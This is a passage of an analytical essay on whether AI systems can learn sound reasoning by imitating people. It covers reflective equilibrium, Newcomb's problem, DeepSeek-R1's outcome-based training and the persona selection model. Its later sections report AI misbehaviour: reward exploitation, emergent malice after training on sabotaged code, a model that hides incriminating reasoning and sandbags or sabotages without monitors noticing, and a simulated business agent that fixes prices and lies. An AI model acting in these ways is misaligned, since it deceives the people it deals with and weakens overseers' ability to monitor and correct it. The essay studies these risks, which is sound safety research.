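In reply, Christiano described an AI that keeps a group of people safe in a closed community, gathers resources on their behalf, and hands over control when they are ready. The group could spend 100 years on some questions and leave the rest for another 100. At first they would only have to become a little wiser without losing their values, for example by learning how to deliberate better, rather than solve philosophy. Christiano expected even a single person with one day to think to manage this, and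 a group of ten with ten days to manage it better. The AI would need to understand what it means to keep people secure and give them real control, which he considered much easier than understanding ethics.

Dai doubted that so little was required. He thought the group might make progress on the easy problems and get stuck on the hard ones. Its members would also have to hold off using enormous power until they knew how to use it safely. He asked how many people would vote to go back into the box for a second century. Christiano answered that the community could grow into a city and then a country, so waiting need not be unpleasant. He thought its members would be about as likely to go wrong as people deliberating anywhere else.

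His reply deals well with the fear of a deadline but is weaker on divergence. Two such communities could both become wiser by their own standards and still end up far apart. Choosing between them would then require another standard.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) denies that a shortage of thinking time is humanity's main problem. He thinks that people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise it, that much of their morality is a contest for status, and that flattery or a plausible argument can lead them badly astray. AIs that sincerely helped such people to think for longer wouldn't necessarily make things turn out well. His main hope is that humanity has somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long time, and might continue to if nobody gains the power to derail it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has advocated a "long reflection" before humanity makes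 irreversible choices, replied that he saw the long reflection and Dai's long self-correction as parts of the same thing. He also thought the progress came from a messy process that included politics, civil society and religion as well as philosophy.

That history offers only limited support for HCH. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that moral progress came from ideas spreading among many people with different blind spots, who could point out one another's errors. HCH consists of copies of one person, although designers could build a version with copies of several people. The commenter also thought that the order in which people learn things affects the conclusions they reach. Someone who reads world history before philosophy may judge the philosophy differently, even with a perfect memory.

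Some evidence about a person's values comes only from first-hand experience. The commenter imagined a student who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for more than ten years, and finds out in her first month of work that she hates it. Copies who each exist for an hour can read about that experience but can't have it, however many of them there are.

Idealisation can therefore give the hospital's manager time, rest and any fact that somebody knows how to look up. It doesn't change her methods, including her sense of which questions are worth asking and which answers are good enough. Coherent extrapolated volition would improve her methods too, but it would start from her present idea of the person she ought to be.

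## Does human practice settle what counts as correct reasoning?

All the substitutes for a theory of correct reasoning rely on people's standards at some point. If those standards are only a rough guide to correct reasoning, a machine built on them could make mistakes that further copying would never reveal. But if correct reasoning is just whatever reasoning people accept after enough reflection, there is nothing further to discover by developing a theory.

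### Adjusting rules and inferences to each other

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies a rule of inference, such as the rule that if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true. Proving it from other rules only raises the same question about those rules. Goodman answered that people justify rules and particular inferences by adjusting them to each other. They change a rule if it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. Once the two agree, he thought, neither needs further support. The philosopher John Rawls later called this agreement *reflective equilibrium*.

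Suppose the hospital's managers follow the rule that a ward is safer when its recorded infection rate falls. The rule implies that a ward becomes perfectly safe when it stops testing. Nobody accepts that, so the managers limit the rule to wards where testing has stayed the same. They then have to take back their praise for a ward whose rate fell just after it switched to a less sensitive test.

Goodman proposed the same account for induction, as Stich and Nisbett (1980) explain in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*. He hoped to "dissolve" the problem of why past experience should be a guide to the future. On his view, if people's rules for learning from experience fit the inferences they accept, nobody needs to prove that the rules will work.

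If human practice settles what counts as correct reasoning, a machine could learn all there is to know about correct reasoning by learning which inferences people accept, which rules they hold, and how they settle conflicts between the two. Copying finished plans wouldn't be enough, because a manager may write a plan without ever comparing it with her own rules.

### Cohen's defence of ordinary reasoners

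By the 1970s, psychologists had collected many experiments in which most people gave the wrong answer to simple problems of logic or probability. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no such experiment could show that ordinary adults reason by bad rules.

He relied on linguists' distinction between competence and performance. A speaker's competence is her knowledge of her language, and her performance is what she says, including when she is tired or loses track of a long sentence. Linguists work out the grammar of English from what its speakers find acceptable on reflection. They could never discover that all English speakers are wrong about English grammar, because those judgments are their evidence for it.

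Jonathan Cohen thought reasoning worked in the same way. He argued that philosophers have to test their principles of how people ought to reason against intuitions about particular arguments, and that psychologists have to start from the same intuitions to describe people's underlying ability to reason. Both should therefore arrive at the same rules, so the ability can't fall short of the standard for correct reasoning. On his view, people who do badly in an experiment may have slipped, misunderstood the question or lacked some schooling, or the experimenter may have judged them by the wrong standard.

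If he was right, a machine should copy people's competence but not their slips. A majority vote would remove only some of the slips, so designers would also need to ask people which answers they still stand by after reconsidering them.

But the comparison with grammar is weakest where mistakes do the most harm. English speakers can't all be wrong about English, because their usage makes the language what it is. Hospital managers' expectations don't make an outbreak more or less likely, so they could all be wrong about the risk.

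### When people endorse a fallacy

Stich and Nisbett had already argued that people can be wrong even on reflection. Their best-known example is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a chance event becomes more likely the longer it fails to happen. A fair coin that has landed tails five times in a row still has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads next time, but many people think that heads is due. Some also accept the general rule behind this belief. Henry Coppée's *Elements of Logic*, a nineteenth-century textbook, taught that a face of a die becomes more certain to appear the longer it goes without appearing.

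A person who accepts both a rule and the inferences that follow from it has no conflict to resolve, so on Goodman's account her reasoning is justified. Stich and Nisbett considered some rules that people accept in this way "patently invalid" and concluded that something was seriously wrong with the account.

Suppose every ward has a 10 per cent chance of an outbreak each month, whatever happened in earlier months. A manager thinks that a ward with no outbreak for a year is overdue for one, and that a ward with an outbreak last month is safe for a while. She moves half the testing staff from the second ward to the first. On reflection, she endorses both the rule and her use of it here. A machine that copies her reasoning will learn the gambler's fallacy, even if it copies only the judgments she endorses on reflection.

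A defender of Goodman could reply that she hasn't reflected long enough. If she learned some probability theory, or kept a count of outbreaks, she would probably give up the rule. That is a good reply, but it implies that her present practice doesn't settle the matter, and the count would reveal her mistake whether or not it fitted her other beliefs. Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout drop the appeal to practice. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, they hold that reasoning is excellent to the extent that it reliably and efficiently gets good results. A hospital can apply this standard to forecasts of outbreaks, but it is harder to apply to questions whose answers nobody can check.

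Another repair is to count only the considered judgments of experts. Designers would then have to decide who the experts are, and different groups may each reach their own equilibrium. Stich (1988) argued in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* that people can't use reflective equilibrium to decide which of several ways of thinking to adopt. A review of his *Collected Papers, Volume 2* lists some candidates: ordinary people, analytic philosophers, Westerners in general, East Asians, or the Yanomami of the Amazon. Anyone who trains an imitator makes this choice when they decide whose reasoning to put in the training data.

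### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers disagree about how to choose in Newcomb's problem. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday, a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would take both.

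One argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and in either case taking both gives her $1,000 more. The opposing argument is that people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave rich. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, they get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

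Jack Spencer, in a review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, suggests that realistic versions of the puzzle might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. A program playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself faces much the same choice, and an AI could be in this position because it may have many copies.

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) describes a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Of the 1,785 who took part, 714 skipped Newcomb's problem or didn't know it well enough to answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. The table compares the answers of the rest with those of the decision theorists among them, and with those of *Scientific American* readers who sent in their opinions in 1974 after Martin Gardner wrote about the problem in the magazine.

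| Group | People | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| *Scientific American* readers | 652 | 74% | 26% |

Another 31 per cent of the philosophers gave other responses, such as "undecided". The readers chose to write in, so they may not be typical of the public. But an imitator of the decision theorists would usually take both boxes, and an imitator of the readers would usually take one. Taking the most probable answer, as a language model does at a low temperature, would only make each imitator follow its own group more consistently.

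An AI that reproduces the split among philosophers can do worse than one that always follows either side. Suppose two hospitals run copies of the same AI during an outbreak, and each has spare isolation beds. If a hospital lends its beds, three of the other hospital's patients are saved, but one of its own dies. Each hospital therefore has two fewer deaths if both lend than if both keep their beds. Suppose the AI copies the philosophers who took a side, and so lends with a probability of 44 per cent. If the two copies draw their answers separately, about half the time only one hospital lends, and it has one more death than if both had kept their beds.

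Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher, thought an AI might be able to avoid such questions. If it helps people with the limited things they want now and keeps them able to reflect later, it may not need a settled decision theory, because people may not have one either. She thought this ought to work but wouldn't be too surprised if it became messy once somebody tried to make it precise. The AI also can't postpone the question when the hospital needs the beds tonight. It has to lend or keep them, and whatever rule it follows is in effect its decision theory.

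### Philosophers in a black box

Wei Dai set out the options for dealing with unsolved philosophical problems in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). He had in mind an AI with enough power to shape the whole future, whose designers want that future to be as good as possible. Such an AI would need answers in ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and most other areas of philosophy. Dai saw three ways to supply them:

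- *Normative AI*: people solve the problems first and program in the answers. Philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries, and the designers would also have to foresee every problem the AI might ever meet.
- *Black-box metaphilosophical AI*: the AI uses the minds of human philosophers to solve the problems, although its designers don't understand what doing philosophy is.
- *White-box metaphilosophical AI*: people understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm.

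Dai thought the black box approach, which relies on human practice, was risky because designers can't easily test or repair something they don't understand. He also thought an AI might need superhuman abilities before it could work out what the simulated person in Christiano's 2012 proposal would conclude. In that case, its designers would have no safe way to test its philosophy beforehand, and it might cause a disaster while it was powerful but still philosophically incompetent.

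One commenter answered that engineers could test the box and the AI separately. The box would hold only simulated people, so engineers could check it in the ordinary way once they knew how to simulate a brain. They could test the AI by having it evaluate simpler programs whose answers they already knew. Dai replied that cruder AI modelled on the brain would probably arrive before faithful brain simulations, so this plan might come too late.

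His objection applies less to an AI that learns from philosophers' writing without simulating anyone's brain, because people can test it while it is still weak. They would still have trouble judging the results. They could see that the AI has written what a philosopher might write about Newcomb's problem, but no test shows whether the answer is right.

Dai thought the white-box approach was perhaps the most promising, because few people had tried it and nobody had shown it to be impossibly hard. Designers could gradually make such a system more powerful and check whether its philosophy improved to match. But Dai has also said that philosophical progress is hard to define or even recognise, which would make it hard to tell whether the system was improving. A full description of how to do philosophy would also be a large part of the theory of correct reasoning that imitation was meant to replace.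 Dai preferred to make people more intelligent first, for instance by selecting embryos, because that research doesn't have to succeed at the first attempt.

### Learning standards from people who make mistakes

Abram Demski (2020) looked for a position between copying people and writing down the right answers. In *Learning Normativity*, he proposed that AI should learn *normativity*, meaning correct behaviour, or what people try to convey with the word "should". He thinks norms come from a complex negotiation between people, so they need not follow from maximising any set of values.

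A norm can also differ from what people do. The hospital's managers may agree that anyone forecasting a ward closure should look up how long past closures took, even though they rarely do. A system that imitated them would rarely do it either, while one that learned the norm would do it every time.

A system needs human feedback to learn norms, and that feedback contains mistakes. Demski proposes letting the system learn at every level, including how to learn. Suppose the manager rates the AI's plans. At the lowest level, the AI learns which plans she approves of. One level up, it learns how to interpret her ratings, for example that she approves almost anything on a Friday evening. Above that, it learns how to judge such corrections, perhaps because she tells it that disagreeing with her is no reason to discount her rating. The levels continue without end, and the AI treats every one as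 open to correction.

Nobody can give feedback on infinitely many levels, so the system has to apply a lesson from one level to others. If it learns to distrust hasty approval of plans, it should also distrust hasty approval of its methods. People should be able to comment on its reasons as well as its conclusions. For example, the manager might like a hygiene plan but object that the system chose it only because it lowers the recorded rate.

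Demski's follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, connects this to Goodhart's law, since designers have no perfect measure of good behaviour. The usual remedy is to make the system uncertain about what people value. Demski also wants it to be uncertain about how to resolve that uncertainty. He thought each of his requirements could be met separately, and that the interesting problem was to meet them together. His proposal is a research plan, and nobody has shown that a capable system could work this way.

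Learning how much to trust people is useful but dangerous. Suppose the manager gives three verdicts on reducing the number of tests, two against and one in favour. If the AI began undecided and thinks each verdict has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the odds are nine to one against the reduction. If it has come to think she is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same verdicts give odds of three to two in favour. She can tell the AI that it has misjudged her, but it may discount that message too, because it thinks she is usually wrong. Even a system that can be corrected at every level needs starting assumptions good enough that it continues to take corrections into account.

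### Bad advice about how to reason

Demski's method depends on people being able to improve a system's reasoning by commenting on it. Another AI safety researcher raised a doubt about this in response to Stuart Armstrong's proposal to collect people's preferences, including those about how to weigh other preferences, and combine them from the highest level down. The researcher objected that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them.

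A manager might tell the hospital's AI to trust the figures over people's impressions. This is sensible advice for a busy colleague, because the colleague knows when to ignore it. An AI that applied it everywhere would rely on a recorded rate of zero even when nurses say that patients look ill. Unlike a mistaken opinion about a single plan, mistaken advice about reasoning can affect every plan the AI makes.

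One commenter thought the remedy was straightforward. The AI could find all the reasonable interpretations of what people have told it, construct cases where they conflict, and ask people about those cases. For example, it could ask the manager what to do if the figures look good but the nurses are worried. The researcher doubted that this would work for questions about the distant future, because people contradict themselves on such questions and have far too little time to think about them.

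Experiments could measure how well people answer such questions. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, note that people may differ greatly in how well they answer, and that some disagreements will persist even among people who answer equally well. They want researchers to study this with real people now, without waiting for machine learning to improve. A designer could then at least choose advisers who had done well on questions with known answers, though that wouldn't guarantee good advice on Newcomb's problem.

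### Extending concepts as people would

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing only for himself, asks how much of this an AI needs to get right. He treats philosophy partly as a way of coping with distribution shift. People learn a concept such as knowledge, honesty or harm from familiar cases, and philosophy helps them decide how to apply it to unfamiliar ones. They compare their intuitions with a general analysis and revise one or the other, much as Goodman described. AI will create many unfamiliar cases, and people will want AIs to extend human concepts in ways that people would endorse.

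Familiar cases sometimes determine the answer to a new one. Someone who has learned to write the numbers up to 20 in binary can work out 33. But familiar cases can also leave a new one open. A patient who wants to be healthy and one who wants to keep her organs as they are will choose the same treatments today, yet they may disagree completely once surgeons can replace healthy organs with better machines. Carlsmith's example is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. He suspects that no single answer is objectively correct, but people may still care that an AI extends their ethics the way they would. He therefore calls the aim "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy.

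He separates the capability to do this from the disposition to do it. A superintelligent AI would understand better than people do how they extend their concepts, so the capability will probably come eventually. The difficulty is getting the AI to reason that way. He suggests training AIs on excellent examples, especially of people applying a principle to a new case they meet in practice. He also suggests having people evaluate arguments they couldn't have written, and studying how AIs behave when left to reflect.

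Carlsmith doesn't think the match has to be exact. Dai demanded complete answers because he was imagining an AI that decides the whole future, but Carlsmith wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions safely and help people improve their own thinking. The concepts of such an AI need to hold up only under the optimization it will actually apply to them. An AI that behaves honestly, but doesn't try to be as honest as possible, has less reason to search for strange cases of honesty. It might have a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and still behave honestly wherever it matters.

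People also don't need subtle philosophy to recognise the worst conduct, such as an AI killing people or lying about its motives. In a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith compared AI systems to image classifiers, which can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus. An AI with somewhat alien motives will behave oddly on some inputs, but not necessarily on the ones that matter, and not necessarily by seizing power.

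This is a strong reply to the view that every philosophical error is fatal. The hospital's AI doesn't need a complete theory of death to reject a plan that stops all the tests. It may need finer judgment to recognize the same plan when it stops the tests one ward at a time, with a plausible reason for each.

Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. People care a lot about not being manipulated, but they have no clear account of what separates manipulation from legitimate persuasion, and a very capable AI will be able to predict how they will respond to almost anything it says. Asking them may not help. Suppose the hospital's AI knows that the manager will refuse if it asks to "close a ward for a week" and agree if it asks to "prevent 15 infections". Both descriptions are true. The AI has to choose some wording, and its choice will determine her answer. Carlsmith thinks the AIs people use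 for safety research will already be in this position, so developers can't leave the problem for later.

Dai argued in a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that Carlsmith had made the problem look too easy. He thought that if AIs become better than people at most things but remain worse at philosophy, it may be too late to stop, unless the AIs recognise this weakness and what it implies. He also argued that much human philosophy must be wrong because philosophers disagree so much. Developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone else or make AIs reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, and he found neither acceptable. Another commenter warned against building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, since some philosophers reject that method.

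The 2020 survey supports Dai's point about disagreement. Forty-nine per cent of philosophers considered intuition-based philosophy a useful or important method, and 29 per cent leaned against it. Carlsmith answers that "whose philosophy?" resembles the question "aligned with whom?", which every approach to AI safety faces. That is true, but it doesn't help a developer decide whose philosophy to imitate.

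### A simple core, or something like biology

Taylor traced much of the dispute between MIRI and Christiano to opposing intuitions about good reasoning. One is that good reasoning has a simple core that people can discover, since things that look messy or subjective often turn out to follow a simple principle that nobody had noticed. Her example is minimax, a procedure for choosing moves in a game by assuming the opponent will make the best reply. Researchers could in principle have found it by studying how people think when they play.

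Taylor also pointed out that people make good judgments on questions where they get no quick feedback. Astronomers can't visit a distant galaxy to check their predictions about it, yet rules of reasoning that work nearby seem to work there too. This suggests that a few general rules carry over from questions people can check to questions they can't.

The opposing intuition is that good reasoning is as untidy as biology. Evolution is a simple principle that explains much about living things, but nobody can use it to derive how a liver works. Researchers have often tried to work out how people do something, idealise the method, and program a computer to follow it. Deep learning, in which large networks learn their own rules from data, has often produced more capable systems. Taylor found both intuitions at least somewhat convincing.

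The success of deep learning shows that learning is an effective way to acquire good reasoning. It is weaker evidence about whether that reasoning has a simple core, because a network can learn something as simple as arithmetic in a very complicated way.

If correct reasoning has a simple core, human practice is evidence about it, as pupils' answers are evidence about arithmetic, and most people could be wrong about Newcomb's problem. If it has no such core, practice may be the only standard available, and a machine would have to copy much of its detail. Practice may also be the standard for some questions and only evidence for others. The manager's belief that a ward is overdue for an outbreak is false even if everyone accepts it on reflection, because outbreaks don't depend on what people accept. Whether causing one death is worse than failing to prevent three may depend only on what people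 would accept on reflection, and they may never agree.

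## Do current AI models still reason like people?

After pretraining, a language model reasons in patterns it learned from human-written text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, and on problems with checkable answers they often reward any correct answer, however the model reached it. As more of a model's ability comes from this later training, its origin in human text becomes a weaker guide to how it will plan.

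The board game Go provided an early example. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, began with random moves, learned only by playing against itself, and became the stronger player. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network trained this way can't be drawing on human characters when it pursues a goal, because its training included none.

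The rules of Go determine who won, so a program can learn from the results of its games alone. Most questions people ask a language model can't be scored by fixed rules in this way, but many in mathematics and programming can.

### Rewarding answers and ignoring the reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek used those questions to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of showing it worked examples. They told the model only to write out its reasoning and then its answer. Each step of training went as follows:

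1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 problems.
2. A program checked the final answers, by comparing them with known solutions or running the code, and rewarded the correct ones. It also rewarded attempts that kept the reasoning and the answer in their proper places.
3. The researchers' algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average for the 16 attempts at the same problem.
4. Training made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

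If four of the 16 attempts are right, and all are laid out properly, the algorithm subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each right attempt a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat everything in the four right attempts, including any strange steps. The model wrote about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps, and the reward did not depend on the reasoning in any of them.

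DeepSeek included a small KL penalty for departing from a reference model. But every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model, so the penalty slowed how quickly the model moved away from its human-trained starting point without limiting how far it could go.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking its most common answer over several attempts raised this to 86.7 per cent. Both scores are well above the average for human competitors.

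The model also wrote longer and longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often. During one algebra problem, it wrote "Wait, wait", wrote of an "aha moment", and started again. Nobody had taught it to do this, but people write such things when they notice a mistake, and the model had been trained on a great deal of human writing. Most likely, it picked up the habit in pretraining and the reward made it more common.

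### The price of readable reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. Bilingual people also switch languages, so this doesn't by itself make the reasoning unlike a person's. But it suggests that training was no longer keeping the reasoning readable, since a mixed-language solution received the same reward as a clear one.

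DeepSeek first trained the model it released, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking. It then added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This reward made the model perform slightly worse, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. Even a slight loss in performance gives a developer in a close race some reason to drop human-like reasoning.

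A later stage of R1's training again used imitation learning, on about 800,000 samples. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), these combined the best of the model's own outputs with non-reasoning material. So the reasoning examples R1 learned from at that stage came largely from an earlier version of itself.

DeepSeek argued against relying on human-written reasoning because it is hard to collect in large numbers, carries human cognitive biases into the model, limits the model's performance to the level of the writers, and keeps it from exploring better, "non-human-like" ways to reason. The point about bias is fair, since a model that imitates people perfectly also copies their mistakes. The claim about limited performance was a hypothesis, which R1-Zero's results support for problems with checkable answers. The results can't support it for problems where nobody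 can tell whether a non-human way of reasoning is better or merely scores better.

The hospital's problem is of that kind. It has no answer key for infection plans, so the nearest thing to an automatic check is the recorded infection rate. Suppose a model writes 16 plans, of which 15 improve hygiene and one stops the tests, and the reward is the fall in the recorded rate. DeepSeek's calculation then gives the plan that stops the tests a weight of +3.87 and each hygiene plan −0.26. Training would make the model less likely to propose better hygiene, even though only the hygiene plans would help patients.

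DeepSeek's researchers had run into a version of this problem. They chose not to use a neural network to judge reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs. For general questions they had no alternative, so they used rewards from a judge trained on human preferences, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because they found that more steps could lead the model to exploit that judge too.

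### Characters left over from pretraining

Outcome training changes a model that already contains a great deal of human material, and the result can be read in two ways. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that most of the human material stays in use. To predict stories, speeches and arguments, a model has to represent the people in them, including what they believe and want. Pretraining therefore produces something like an author who can write many characters. Later training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. Marks and colleagues call this account the *persona selection model*.

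Their best evidence comes from training that has surprisingly broad effects. When researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code that a user had asked for, it also began to express a wish to harm humans, though the programming exercises never mentioned harming anyone. A person who secretly sabotages a customer's code is more likely than others to be malicious, so the training pushed the model towards a malicious character. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user openly asked for insecure code, the model learned to write the same code without the wider change in behaviour. This difference is hard to explain if training only strengthens particular outputs.

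For the hospital, this would mean that rewarding the AI for one dishonest report could both teach it to write dishonest reports and make it more like the sort of manager who writes them. Such a manager may be dishonest about other things too.

Researchers have also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that controlled much of this broad misbehaviour. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Another group found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction is also present in the pretrained versions, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may overstate the support for their view, because patterns that come from human text may be easier for researchers to recognise than patterns that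 a network develops later.

Some of the models' behaviour looks far from human. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, one Claude model reasoned that it was, answered that it wasn't, and then apologised. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is portraying a human-like character badly here, as a weak author might give a scientist a false line. That may be right, but an account is difficult to refute when it counts human behaviour as evidence in its favour and explains inhuman behaviour as a poor performance.

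A coin-toss experiment tests the account more directly. The experimenters gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message to continue, in which a user was about to toss a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. A faithful imitator of human text would have made the two equally likely, and the pretrained model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each about 50 per cent over many versions of the test. Training the Assistant had therefore changed the model's predictions about a coin toss, even when it was writing the user's words.

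Marks and colleagues don't claim to know how complete their account is, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network has no aims of its own and only works out what its characters would do. At the other, it plays the Assistant for purposes that nobody understands. In a middle case, training for a goal such as keeping users engaged could teach the network to switch between characters. Each character might then behave as a person would, even though the switching served an aim that none of them had.

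Whether current models still reason like people depends largely on whether later training teaches them anything new or only brings out what they learned in pretraining. The evidence Marks and colleagues cite is mixed. In one study, language models had trouble learning codes that were rare in their pretraining text. In another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. Developers increased this kind of training substantially during 2025, and by the end of the year Marks and colleagues had not found their account a worse guide to models' behaviour, though this was an impression and they had not measured it. They expect much larger training runs to make it more likely that models develop aims that don't belong to any human-like character.

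### Why a predictor of people may not think like one

Yudkowsky gave the opposing view in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), arguing that predicting the next word of everything on the internet could require more than human intelligence. For example, the internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. Whoever wrote the list could pick 67 and 71 and multiply them to get 4,757. A predictor sees 4,757 first and has to find the factors. With large enough primes, the list is still easy to write but practically impossible to predict.

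Yudkowsky concluded that prediction is harder than being a person and a different task, so it would be surprising if a system trained to predict came to think as people do. He compared this to predicting how a piece of flint will break, which people don't do by resembling flint.

A commenter objected that the argument shows only that being human isn't enough to predict all human text. Real models don't predict all of it. Given a product of two enormous primes, a model can guess badly and incur the loss. So the argument shows that human ability need not limit what a model might learn from prediction, but it doesn't show how any existing model works.

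*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that a model's training task doesn't reveal what kind of thing the model is. In a sense, people are predictors too, because brains constantly predict what the senses will report next. Yet nobody concludes that a manager thinking about hygiene is only predicting her next sensation. Likewise, a model's training task leaves open whether its thinking resembles ours.

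The two views conflict less than they seem to. A network could portray a very human character using calculations quite unlike human thought, and in ordinary conversation the character is what matters. The calculations matter more when developers reward the model for results. This training adjusts the entire network to raise the score, so it keeps the human-like character if that solves the problem, but favours any other process that solves it more often. The model may still describe its work in the character's voice after its reasoning has changed.

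### How much of the real process appears in writing

Dewey's proposal to supervise a system's reasoning works only if the visible steps determine the plan. In current systems, the closest thing to those steps is the chain of thought. It could mislead readers if the model did the important reasoning without writing it down, or if it had learned to leave out whatever would alarm them.

In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that, according to Gizmodo, called reading a model's chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI has also said that the practice helped its researchers reduce bad behaviour in its models.

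By September 2026, that visibility had declined. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes went undetected when it carried out sabotage at the testers' request. The system card, a longer safety report published with the model, called the decrease in monitorability "substantial". According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decrease appeared at most output lengths.

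These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they measure its ability to do so, not how often it does so without being told to. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own programming work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but the other finding makes it hard to interpret. If a monitor relies partly on a model's written reasoning, a model that writes fewer incriminating things there will get fewer flags, whether or not it behaves better.

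OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It therefore suggested that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, because a model must still write out much of its reasoning on tasks that need a lot. A plan to close wards across a region would probably leave a long written record. But dropping the tests on one ward takes hardly any thought, and the hospital's first dangerous plan could consist of ten decisions like that.

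A change in design may weaken the written record further. Astra uses *looped Transformers*, networks that pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly, which lets them do more work before writing the next word. Fortune (2026) found several safety experts alarmed that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, producing models whose reasoning nobody could read at all. They were not necessarily worried that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

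The persona selection model doesn't firmly predict whether the chain of thought will stay readable, as Marks and colleagues admit. If a network treats the chain of thought as the Assistant's own thinking, the text should stay readable, because the Assistant thinks in human terms. If the network treats it as rough work for producing the Assistant's answers, training could gradually turn it into a private shorthand. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is slight evidence that this can happen.

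### A business that fixed its prices

Even fully humanlike reasoning can produce a harmful plan. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business and was told to maximise profit. The model colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs.

Businesspeople have behaved this way for centuries, fixing prices and lying to suppliers, and a model that has read about them has plenty of examples. We would also expect the same from a system that simply looks for whatever raises profit. We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the model was copying dishonest traders or maximising profit, because both lead to the same deals.

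The case counts against copying people without choosing which people to copy. A quantilizer would have the same problem, since it gives little protection against bad plans that people often write. The persona selection model suggests choosing the character more carefully. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and others in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse.

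That result shows an odd weakness of imitation, which is that human text includes stories about machines. In one test, experimenters wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a partial sentence about hiding a secret goal, and had the model finish it. The model filled in the goal of making paperclips, the standard example in writing about AI disasters. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training had rewarded an interest in paperclips. Such a goal is available to a model that identifies itself as an AI and has learned from its training text what people expect of AI, but not to one that imitates only hospital managers.

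### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

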